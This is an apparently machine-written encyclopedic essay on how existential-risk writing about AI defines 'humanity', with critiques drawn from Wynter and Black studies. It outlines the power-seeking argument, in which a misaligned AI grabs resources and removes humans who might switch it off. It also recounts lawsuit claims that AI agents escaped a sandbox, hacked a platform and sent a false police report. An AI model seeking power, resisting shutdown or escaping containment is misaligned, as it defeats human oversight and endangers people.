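# Who counts as "humanity" in existential-risk accounts of AI

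## Existential risk from AI and the criticism of its "we"

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers began to analyse it in detail around 2000, and company executives, campaigners, lawyers and heads of government have since begun to discuss it. Nearly all of them describe it as a danger to "humanity" or to "us". In a smaller body of writing, most of it from the humanities, critics ask whom those words cover and who gets to use them.

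Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses the usual wording. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, expects a rite of passage that will "test who we are as a species". He writes that humanity will soon receive power on a scale that is hard to imagine, and he doubts whether "our" social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it.

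Amodei takes several things for granted here. He treats humanity as a single recipient of power, but nobody hands power to eight billion people at once. A few companies, including his own, build the systems, and somebody will own and operate them. He also compares humanity to an adolescent, who is one person with one life ahead, so the metaphor puts every society at the same point of the same development. Amodei knows that this is too simple. The third danger on his list is that a dictator or a rogue company could use AI to dominate everyone else, which makes sense only if humanity consists of parties with opposed interests. So he drops the universal "we", the first-person plural by which a writer speaks for all human beings, when his argument requires it, and returns to it afterwards.

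Critics of this "we" may be objecting to different things. The membership question is who counts among those who would die or lose their future. The value question is whose lives, and which kind of life, make losing that future so bad. The authority question is who speaks for humanity, and whose idea of the human stands for everyone's. The exposure question is who suffers harm short of everyone's death, how soon, and how badly. Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. For example, Amodei could be right that a hostile AI would spare nobody and still have no mandate to speak for people who have never heard of his company.

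### Three definitions

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave "existential risk" its standard meaning. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they threaten (one person, a group, or all of humankind) and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and "endurable", while a fatal crash is personal and "terminal". Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. They would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and in such a case, he wrote, "humankind as a whole is imperiled".

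The neighbouring box in Bostrom's grid, for risks that are terminal but local, matters a good deal to his critics. His examples are genocide, which he notes in passing happened to several Indian nations, and permanent enslavement. The scheme therefore places the destruction of a people one step below existential risk, because the rest of humankind goes on. He later lists world wars, epidemics and industrial disasters and concludes that, although they are tragic for the people they strike, even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

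That is correct as a statement about the survival of the species, which did recover. But it is not obvious that anybody occupies the perspective of humankind as a whole, and the people who died in one of the ripples certainly did not. The essay *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies* calls analysis of this kind "unnecessarily callous" towards historical mass violence. A co-author of the book *Calamity Theory* (2021) wrote it for CAPAS, a Heidelberg research centre on ideas of apocalypse.

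Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) redefined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to ruin for good most of its "potential for desirable future development". The important addition is "desirable", because somebody now has to decide which developments are desirable before anyone can tell whether a future counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that the seriousness of a risk depends on a standard of evaluation, and he adopts a simplified version of one family of moral theories to supply it. He also lets "humanity" include non-human successors, and he counts it as a catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible control over nature.

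In *The Precipice*, written for a wider public, Ord (2020), another Oxford philosopher, shortens the definition to "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", replacing "intelligent life" with "humanity". He also compares humanity to a person growing up, as Amodei would later do. Ord places present-day humanity in "its earliest infancy", with a long adulthood ahead if it survives its own immaturity.

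Ord came to existential risk from work on global poverty and has pledged to give away at least a tenth of his income for life, so it would be a mistake to read his position as indifference to the poor. He changed course because, he argues, people of the future may be even less able than today's dispossessed to protect themselves from the risks to which people today expose them.

### How a misaligned AI could cause extinction

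In the usual argument, developers train an AI system on many tasks and reward it for success. The main strategy that helps with nearly every task is acquiring power, which includes getting more computers, money and access, and limiting interference. The system therefore develops a general tendency to seek power, either for its own sake or as a means to completing its tasks. If it is also "misaligned", meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, people become an obstacle, because they might switch it off and they use land and energy that it could put to other purposes. Once the system is capable enough to win such a conflict, it takes control, and humans lose their power or die, perhaps only as a side effect. Bostrom sketched a crude version in 2002, in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system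 into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

This mechanism does not select victims by race, nationality or wealth. A machine that takes the planet apart for raw material would kill shareholders and miners alike, which is a good reason to say "everyone" when describing the last step, but not when describing the steps before it.

Even people who take the sequence seriously disagree about how likely it is. Amodei outlines the argument but rejects its strongest form, in which training inevitably leads to a seizure of power, because he thinks it treats vague reasoning about incentives as proof. He accepts a looser version, in which AI systems pick up strange behaviours for many reasons, some of those behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some of these will be destructive, at first on a small scale and later perhaps for humanity as a whole.

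### From philosophy into public statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

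Unlike the philosophers' definitions, the sentence mentions only extinction and not lost potential, which spares the signatories from having to agree on what a good future would be. It also has no word for those who would go extinct, so readers supply "humanity" themselves without noticing. The Center's release also called it crucial to address the harms that people across the world already feel, so it did not play the distant danger off against present ones.

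In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the academic literature on the subject.

The next large appeal concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, released the appeal on 22 October 2025 and later counted almost 65,000 signatures. Hinton signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would give the public a say, which partly answers the question of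 authority.

Claims about what humanity wants can rest on a poll of one country. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre says that the institute did ask, and that people find it unacceptable. The institute had polled Americans, 64% of whom wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Opinion elsewhere may well be similar, but the United States has about 4% of the world's people, and Aguirre presents their answer as humanity's. This is a clear example of what the critics complain about, and it comes from a campaign whose central argument is that the companies should get consent.

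In November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs first describe incidents with particular victims, then turn to humanity as a whole. In July, hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. Other agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. In the next paragraph, the plaintiffs write about "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet".

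They rely heavily on the defendants' own words for that larger claim. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 of a threat to "the continued existence of humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants humanity to keep control of superintelligence so that it "serves rather than endangers us". Those who want to halt the work and those doing it thus claim to speak for the same "us" but draw opposite conclusions about what "we" should do.

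The same week, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk for the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" in the way that "humans today call the shots". In that situation, anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Takeover is a different outcome from extinction, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process.

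The comparison works, but it undermines the definition. If an ordinary person cannot stop the US military, then only some humans call the shots today, and many others live with the results. Someone could accept Christiano's 10% estimate and still want the definition corrected. Christiano could fairly answer that people without power can at least sometimes vote out, strike against or shame those who have it, and that a takeover would end this too.

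### Three traditions of criticism

Scholars in Black studies use the history and thought of Black people as a starting point for understanding the modern world. The field grew out of student campaigns in the United States in the late 1960s. Its most important writer for this debate is the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who uses "Man" to name the Western, middle-class, white idea of the human that is treated as universal.

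Postcolonial theory studies what European empires did to the societies they ruled, and how the effects persist in politics, culture and scholarship. Writers in this tradition and the closely related decolonial one use "coloniality" for the ranking of peoples and knowledge that outlasted formal colonial rule.

Critical posthumanism is a tradition in the humanities that questions whether the human is the measure of value. It differs from transhumanism, the view that it is good to use technology to explore ways of being beyond the human.

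Criticism also comes from within the study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the field often speaks of humanity as a whole while relying on a combination of moral views that few people share. Yet they call the growing academic attention to human extinction "commendable and overdue" and grant that an unrepresentative view may still be true. The essay for CAPAS likewise says Bostrom is right that these dangers need urgent study.

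Most of the criticism concerns the framing of the risk, meaning which words and values are used to present it to the public and who presents it. It leaves open how probable the danger is. A reader who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% has the same grounds for asking who "we" are as one who puts it at 50%.

Bareis and colleagues are an exception in that they question plausibility. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to support them. But they ran their search in September 2024, almost two years before the OpenAI agents' break-in, so the papers they reviewed could not include cases of that sort. A danger can also be real even if the literature about it is badly argued. Judging how large the danger is requires evidence about how AI systems behave and how well their makers can control them, which a theory of who counts as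 human cannot provide.

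## What "humanity" means in definitions of existential risk

Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what "humanity" means in the definition, and philosophers who write about extinction have not agreed on its meaning. Finneron-Burns finds in *‘Humanity’* that they use the word in several ways and seldom define it.

### Four senses of one word

The simplest sense of "humanity" is everyone alive today, roughly eight billion people. This is close to the dictionary meaning, and it is probably what most people understand when someone warns that AI could kill "all of us". But it excludes people not yet born. Everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years whatever happens with AI, and nobody would call that extinction, because other people will have been born by then.

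The concept of extinction requires thinking of humanity as a biological species, *Homo sapiens*, that persists through time. Finneron-Burns compares it to a forest, which lasts as long as new trees replace the ones that die. The Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, gives two reasons why existential catastrophe cannot simply mean the end of the species. First, humanity must end at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be prevented. Second, it would not in itself be a concern if people's descendants evolved so far that biologists would call them a new species.

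This is why Bostrom prefers "Earth-originating intelligent life". He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". Ord reaches a similar view by different reasoning. He writes about humans because they are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons, but if people "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he writes in *The Precipice*, then "humanity" in his definition "should be taken to include them". *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a commentary on the book by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the passage at length. Greaves treats Ord's "humanity" as shorthand for Bostrom's longer phrase.

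The differences between these definitions matter little for most purposes, but they matter for AI. Bostrom's wording requires intelligence, Ord's requires moral agency, and Greaves adds sentience, the capacity to feel. A machine that plans brilliantly but feels nothing and ignores moral argument would meet only Bostrom's requirement. The standard extinction story involves roughly this kind of machine. Taken literally, Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes the machine, so such life would survive even if the machine killed everyone.

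In 2002 Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the "bangs", his name for disasters in which intelligent life suddenly goes extinct, so he clearly did not mean the machine's survival to count as the survival of intelligent life. Perhaps he would not call such a machine alive. If he would, the disaster is existential only under the other half of his definition, the lost potential for "desirable" development. In that case, even the deaths of all human beings would count as existential only given a judgement about which futures are desirable.

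Ord also uses "humanity" in a fourth sense, as a single agent. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, he says that people should ask "What should humanity do?" as well as what they or their countries should do. Humanity in this sense can make decisions, grow wiser and have a potential of its own. Finneron-Burns points out how much this agent differs from any actual person. She is forty, expects to live about 43 more years, and does not expect to make a scientific discovery or sing at the Royal Opera House, though Ord's "our potential" includes her.

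Treating humanity as a single agent is a perspective Ord suggests adopting. He also mentions humanity's "internal strife", so he is not claiming that the agent already exists. People talk about companies and nations in the same way without much harm. But humanity has no equivalent of a company's board or a nation's government, which let anyone find out who decided what.

### What it would be to lose a potential

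Most definitions of existential catastrophe rely on the idea of a lost potential, and Greaves tries three ways of making it precise.

One option, equating humanity's potential with the best future still possible, fails because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. Her more realistic example is a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is then as good as it was before, even though something has obviously gone terribly wrong.

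Another approach is to ask how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too, because a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely when people cannot be expected to follow the best course. The problem seems to come from treating humanity as a single agent. Such an agent could simply end the dictatorship, but its actual rulers and subjects do not act together.

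That leaves expected value. List the possible futures, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. An existential catastrophe is then an event that removes a large fraction of the total. In slightly simplified notation, an event C qualifies if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V assigns a value to each possible future, and p gives the probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports. The left side is the expected value lost if C happens, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost if X, the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, happens. The fraction α is somewhat arbitrary, and Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would do. She also wants p_C to reflect only what C would cause, not what it would be evidence for. Otherwise, discovering that a dictatorship is permanent would count as a catastrophe, even though the catastrophe happened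 when the dictatorship took over.

Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation and extinction would reduce this to 0. A dictatorship then takes over, leaving a 99% chance of a future worth 5 and a 1% chance of escape to a future worth 100. The expected value falls to 5.95, a loss of just over 94, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe on either threshold, even though everyone is still alive and escape is still possible.

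The formula does not specify V. Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which follows easily if one adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. She acknowledges that this is controversial. Some philosophers doubt that it is bad for people never to come into existence, others give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, and a few think other animals would be better off without humans. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* treats how far humanity's survival is morally desirable as an open question. Bostrom noted in 2002 that his category of bangs rests on the assumption that being alive is no worse than not being alive.

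Cremer and Kemp think existential risk should be defined without reference to value, because including value ties the whole field to one group's values. They would study extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of either. Ord and his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested definitions without evaluative terms to Greaves, but she was not persuaded. Existing definitions of this kind cover only extinction, so they leave out a permanent dictatorship.

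Cremer and Kemp could answer by listing outcomes in plain words, such as extinction, permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship. That would be an improvement for public use, since people who disagree about why these outcomes are bad could still agree to prevent them. Somebody would have to choose the list, but a list is easier to dispute than an unspecified V.

### Four test cases

The table applies each sense to four outcomes. "Yes" means the outcome is an existential catastrophe under the definition at the head of the column.

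| Outcome | Everyone now alive: all die at once | *Homo sapiens*: premature extinction | Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life: premature extinction | Humanity as an agent: loss of most of its potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing follows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the future would have been good on the whole |
| Everyone dies, but conscious digital successors thrive | Yes | Yes | No | No, if the successors' future is good enough |
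| Nine in ten die and the rest recover | No | No | No | No, unless recovery looked very unlikely at the time |
| People live well for a billion years without major technological progress | No | No | No | Yes for Bostrom; for Greaves it depends on V and on whether some event closed off a better future |

The senses differ most on whether digital successors count as humanity. Greaves writes that replacement by intelligent, sentient machines "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view". On this view, killing eight billion people and replacing them with such machines would still be the worst crime in history under any of the four definitions, but it would not be the kind of catastrophe the field exists to prevent.

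Some people go further and welcome humanity's replacement. Finneron-Burns quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor".

Finneron-Burns wants a definition under which replacing humans counts as extinction. She takes humanity to be human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She explains why the bodies matter using the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to human beings. It can matter to human beings that human beings do the thinking and singing, even if it may make no difference from that cosmic point of view.

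She concludes from her definition that humanity would have ended if every human being lived a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government, because flourishing is part of what humanity is. She means the collective and does not deny that the sufferers are human, but it would still be strange to tell them that humanity had died out. Her definition makes the existence of humanity depend on a standard for a good life. Critics of the universal "we" look for this kind of slip, and it occurs here even though the definition was designed to include human beings.

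The scenario in which nine in ten people die, about seven billion deaths, has no plain "yes" in any column. Bostrom calls disasters of this kind "endurable", but adds that the label does not mean acceptable or minor. The last column has a qualified answer because Greaves judges events by the evidence available beforehand. If the survivors had seemed almost certain never to rebuild, the event could have been an existential catastrophe when it struck, even if they later recovered. The recovery would then be what she calls an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as existential catastrophes are bad.

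The example of a billion good years comes from Cremer and Kemp, who note that such a future is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's account because it never reaches technological maturity. They object that this makes it morally equivalent to extinction in a nuclear war. That overstates the point, since two outcomes can both pass a threshold without being equally bad. Greaves gives a reason to resist calling such a future a catastrophe. A catastrophe is normally an event, and never settling other planets, for example, is not an event. On her account, an event that made settlement much less likely could still qualify as an existential catastrophe.

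Even on a generous reading, Bostrom's definition of existential risk awkwardly excludes the deaths of seven billion people if humanity recovers, but includes a billion years of good lives. That ranking would baffle someone who thinks of humanity as everyone now alive, or as the species. It makes sense only if humanity is an agent with a potential, and if that potential is mostly technological.

### If everyone dies, nobody is left out

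A defender of the universal "we" can reply that all this is irrelevant. On this view, the word "humanity" could wrongly exclude people only if some of them were outside the group in danger, and extinction kills everyone.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is the clearest example. Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claim that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they say this is not hyperbole. The claim does not require a theory of what makes someone human, a count of future people or any interest in space.

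This answers the charge that the word "humanity" leaves people out, but only in the case of extinction, and that forecast is disputed. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who recommends the book on its own website, says he is sceptical that AI's current course will lead to extinction. Existential risk also includes outcomes with survivors. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent, and life becomes grim for "the vast majority of humans", while the rulers, who are also human, do well.

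Even if the forecast is right, the reply answers just one of the four questions that critics raise.

In these definitions, "humanity" means those who would die or lose their future. Yudkowsky and Soares include every living human being. Whether future people and digital successors also count depends on the definition, as the table shows.

Answering the value question fills in V by settling whose lives and which kind of life make the loss so bad. Two people can agree that everyone would die and still disagree about this. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has imagined AIs taking over and killing everybody, and asked, "is it so bad?" Yudkowsky and Soares respond in the book's online supplement, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They call the killing "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", which should be enough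 for nearly everyone to think it bad. They also argue that the machine would probably fill the galaxies with nothing worthwhile, perhaps without any consciousness. This second loss matters only to people who care what happens in distant galaxies, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would be horrifying by "cosmopolitan" standards that make room for strange and alien minds.

A correct forecast also does not settle who speaks for humanity or whose idea of the human prevails, just as a correct diagnosis does not give a doctor the right to choose the treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity should build superintelligence "someday", and that a future locked into the values of today's humans would be "outright dystopian". Many people would disagree with one or both. Yudkowsky and Soares's best answer is that nobody has to settle this now, because backing off protects the living and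 keeps the long-term options open.

That is a good argument for delay, but a delay also needs authority. If any group anywhere could kill everyone, a ban has to bind every country, including those that didn't help draft it, and someone has to decide when to lift it. Ord recognizes part of this problem. He wants a public conversation, possibly lasting centuries, about what to do with humanity's potential, and he suggests official representatives for future generations, who cannot vote. He mentions seats in the US Senate and the British House of Lords, which are only examples but would have two countries' institutions represent all future people.

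The exposure question concerns harm short of everyone's death. "Everyone dies" describes only an endpoint that is the same for everyone. It does not specify who gets hurt on the way there, how soon or how badly, or who gets hurt if the endpoint never comes. Greaves's formula also omits this information, because it compares totals without recording who bears the loss. Bostrom gives the example of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which he says would not be an existential risk, although it might be a terminal risk for the cities most likely to be targeted.

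## Sylvia Wynter and the argument that one kind of person stands for the human

Philosophers who define existential risk disagree about whether "humanity" includes future people or conscious machines, but they assume that everyone knows what an ordinary human being is. Wynter (2003) disputes this in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, arguing that every society has its own picture of a proper human being and that the modern West has treated its picture as a description of the whole species. Her essay covers about a thousand years of European history and mentions AI only in passing. Writers on AI have since borrowed its conclusion, usually with no more than a sketch of that history.

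### How a society learns what a human is

Wynter's central term, "descriptive statement", comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. A living body works to keep its characteristics stable, and Bateson thought something similar happens in the mind, so that what people learn tends to preserve who they already are. Wynter applies this idea to whole societies. A society's descriptive statement is its answer to what a human being is, including what is wrong with people who fall short and how they might put it right. Priests, teachers and scholars pass on knowledge that maintains this answer, mostly without meaning to.

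One of her examples comes from Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist who grew up in Martinique. The French colonial schools there taught Black children a demeaning picture of Africa and its people, and the authorities let no Black voice contradict it. The pupils learned to look down on Black people as a normal part of growing up, and so acquired an idea of the human that ranked them near the bottom.

People rarely notice that they wrote the description of what a human is themselves, because they credit it to their ancestors, to God or to nature. In medieval Europe, the Church taught that people were sinful by nature, and it ranked its celibate clergy above everyone else. Scholars saw the same order in the sky, where perfect heavens circled a base and motionless Earth, and on the map, where some regions were supposedly outside God's grace and uninhabitable. Astronomers could make good predictions within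 this scheme, but it also gave laypeople a reason to think their low rank was part of the universe's design.

### From Christian to rational man to economic man

Renaissance scholars outside the clergy wrote a new description of the human. In the Italian philosopher Pico della Mirandola's retelling of Genesis, Adam never falls. God places him at the midpoint of creation and lets him choose whether to sink to the level of the beasts or use his reason to rise towards the angels. Wynter calls this figure Man1, a rational being who shows his reason by obeying the laws of the state. If God had made the world for human beings, they could hope to understand it, and Wynter credits this idea with opening the way for Copernicus and the physical sciences.

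The Spanish conquest of the Americas shows the other side of the change. Spain first claimed the land on religious grounds, under which Christians could dispossess and enslave "Enemies of Christ", people who had heard the gospel and refused it. But no apostle had reached the Americas, so the people there could not have refused it. Spanish jurists tried to solve this problem with the Requisition, a Latin document that a notary read aloud to people an expedition was about to attack. Anyone who then refused Christianity and Spanish rule became an enemy of Christ. The Cenú people answered that the pope "must have been drunk", since he had given away what was not his.

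The Scottish theologian John Mair found a better excuse in Aristotle's idea that some people are slaves by nature. The royal historian Ginés de Sepúlveda used this idea in the 1550s in a dispute with the missionary Bartolomé de Las Casas. Sepúlveda took Aztec human sacrifice as proof that the Aztecs lacked natural reason. Las Casas replied that sacrificing innocents for the good of the community was a terrible mistake, but one that reasoning people could make.

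Wynter's argument depends on the difference between these two positions. Christians knew that other peoples had other gods, even if they thought those gods false. People who believe that reason requires their own way of life have no similar category for other ways of being human, so they see them only as failures to be human. Europeans came to rank Indians below themselves and Africans lowest of all, as a link between people and apes.

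Other societies also judged strangers by their own standard. Wynter cites a seventeenth-century missionary's report that people in the Congo thought the darkest skin was the most beautiful and found Europeans ugly. But the Congolese didn't claim that their standard applied to the whole world, and they had no empire through which to impose it.

In the nineteenth century, a second version, Man2, replaced the first. Wynter admires what biologists have achieved since Darwin but objects to what the rising European middle class made of his theory. They came to see some people as "selected" by evolution and others as "dysselected", and used success in life to tell them apart. The economist Thomas Malthus added the idea that scarcity was the great threat to human beings. The model human was now a breadwinner or investor who had mastered scarcity. In this view, the poor, the jobless and the colonised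 had failed to master it, and Black people again stood at the bottom, as supposed proof that the ranking of people was real.

Wynter uses "overrepresentation" to mean treating Man as if he were the whole of humanity. In practice, she writes, people equate the well-being of the "Western and westernized" global middle classes with that of the species. When she wrote, a fifth of the world's people owned four-fifths of its resources, while about four billion lived on the edge of hunger. Someone who looked only at the better-off could call that world a success for humanity.

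Wynter relies on established historians for most of these episodes, which are the best-supported part of the essay. Her claim that Europeans needed to degrade other peoples to form their new idea of themselves is harder to check. A historian could accept every episode and still think that settlers wanted land and labour and came up with justifications afterwards. Las Casas thought so, and accused the settlers of slandering the Indians in order to rob them. Wynter agrees that the slander was useful but insists that it was not arbitrary, because it also followed from the new description of the human. The episodes are compatible with both explanations.

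### The scope of AI safety as a description of the human

Mírian Silva, of the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Serena Oduro, of the Data & Society Research Institute, apply Wynter's argument to AI safety, the research and policy meant to prevent severe harm from capable AI. The argument of Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The modern Western idea of the human is Man, and Europeans formed it by placing Black and Indigenous people below the human.
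2. People who hold this idea take Man's well-being for everyone's.
3. AI companies, government safety institutes and research non-profits now decide which AI risks to test for, what counts as evidence and which failures demand action.
4. They have settled on weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control over AI. They leave racism and discrimination to "ethics" and "fairness", and treat them as less important.
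5. Severity does not explain where they draw this line. Anti-Blackness, the treatment of Black people as less than human, has itself been catastrophic, since it served to justify slavery and colonial rule and still leads people to accept Black deaths.
6. The scope of AI safety therefore works as a descriptive statement. Those who set it settle whose harm is a catastrophe and whose is only bias.

Silva and Oduro conclude that nobody can achieve safety while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed, and that the "us" safety researchers want to protect is Man. They also present a genealogy linking the field to eugenics, and they survey conference papers, finding that none of 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities.

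The claim about who decides is the easiest to defend. The leading developers publish frameworks listing the model capabilities that would require them to add safeguards or withhold a model. They write these frameworks internally, without public deliberation, and most include no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in hiring, housing or the courts. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA, the chip company, lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

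However, their version of Man, the wealthy, white elite, is narrower than Wynter's, which includes westernised middle classes around the world. A software engineer in Bangalore more or less fits Wynter's version but not theirs. The difference matters for AI because members of these middle classes build and study the systems in many countries, and a theory about a white elite would describe them badly.

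### Earlier uses of Wynter in writing on AI

Critics used Wynter's work to challenge AI ethics before they used it to challenge AI safety. Dancy and Saucier (2021), in *AI and Blackness*, argue that researchers who try to remove racial bias from AI systems are treating a symptom of anti-Blackness, which shapes how designers think. They also find anti-Blackness in the contrast between human and artificial intelligence, which they say presupposes an idea of the natural human that excludes Black people.

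As evidence, they examined ConceptNet, a public database of word meanings that scores how closely two terms are related. Its makers had already applied a method for reducing bias. "Black man" still scored 0.324 with "beast", while "white man" scored 0.031. With "inhuman", the scores were 0.218 and −0.058.

Those scores are ugly, but others in the same tables show the opposite pattern. "Black man" scored slightly higher than "white man" with "human", and "African American" scored below zero with seven of the eight less-than-human terms. The data were also sparse. ConceptNet held six links for "black man", 41 for "white man" and none for "black woman", so the software had to estimate "black woman" from words with the same opening letters. Dancy and Saucier acknowledge the imbalance and reasonably treat the missing entry as a finding. Their audit shows that de-biasing left some vicious associations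 in place, but it can't show that the idea of the human depends on them.

Their point about facial recognition is stronger. Some systems unfairly misidentify Black faces, and training them on more Black faces is the obvious remedy, but it also gives the police a better tool for watching people they already watch more than others. Whether including people helps them therefore depends on the system they are included in.

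In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) examined publications from the two leading AI ethics conferences. They warn that abstract speculation can draw attention away from harms that people already suffer. As Silva and Oduro recount, Birhane and her colleagues use Wynter to criticise ethicists who inherit from Western philosophy the hope of finding answers that hold for everyone. The criticism therefore applies to fairness researchers too.

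Workman and Dancy (2024), in *Identifying Potential Inlets of Man in the Artificial Intelligence Development Process*, divide AI development into six stages, from choosing a problem to monitoring the finished product, and look for places where developers let Man in. Their best example concerns accuracy scores, and can be illustrated with hypothetical numbers. Suppose 90% of the people in a dataset belong to one group and 10% to another. One model is right about everyone in the large group and nobody in the small one, so it scores 90%. Another is right about 90% of the large group and half of the small one, so it scores 86%. A developer who compares only overall scores will choose the first model, although it is useless to everyone in the small group.

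Because the total doesn't show who bears the errors, the fault in this example can arise without anyone holding a low opinion of anyone else. The example supports the claim that people can mistake one group's well-being for everyone's. But developers can fix this particular fault by reporting a score for each group, without any theory of Man.

Workman and Dancy want to bring the excluded kinds of human back into the structures that people build, but Wynter wants a more drastic change. Global Social Theory, a teaching website, quotes her interpreter Katherine McKittrick, who describes the aim as "undoing and unsettling – not replacing or occupying" Western ideas of the human. On that reading, inviting more people into the category of Man would leave the category unchanged. Silva and Oduro similarly worry that safety researchers might absorb work on race but keep their existing terms.

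### Remaking the human, or giving up on it

Wynter thinks that people can change their description of the human once they recognise that they wrote it. She takes up the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire's 1940s proposal for a science that would begin from language. Researchers would study the stories societies use to define the human, and how those stories act on the brain to produce particular ways of thinking and feeling. Wynter doesn't say what a new description of the human would contain.

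Wynter is clear, though, that there is a human species and that its well-being is worth securing. She uses "we" for the whole species, and she warns that overconsumption in rich countries and overpopulation in poor ones threaten "our human-species habitat". A follower of Wynter could therefore consistently support efforts to prevent extinction.

Wynter would object to what the rescuers hope to do with the future. Bostrom's idea of technological maturity includes economic productivity as well as control over nature, so it sounds very much like the ambition of Man2, who proves himself by mastering scarcity. Her argument therefore bears mainly on the value question and the authority question.

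Afropessimism, a school of thought that Frank B. Wilderson III and others developed in the United States, starts from much of the same history but reaches a bleaker conclusion. In *Afro-Pessimism and the End of Redemption*, Wilderson equates Blackness with slavery and with "social death", and he holds that Black people have no earlier state of social life to return to. The term comes from the sociologist Orlando Patterson's work on slavery. A socially dead person has no honour and no recognised kin, and others may use violence against them for no reason.

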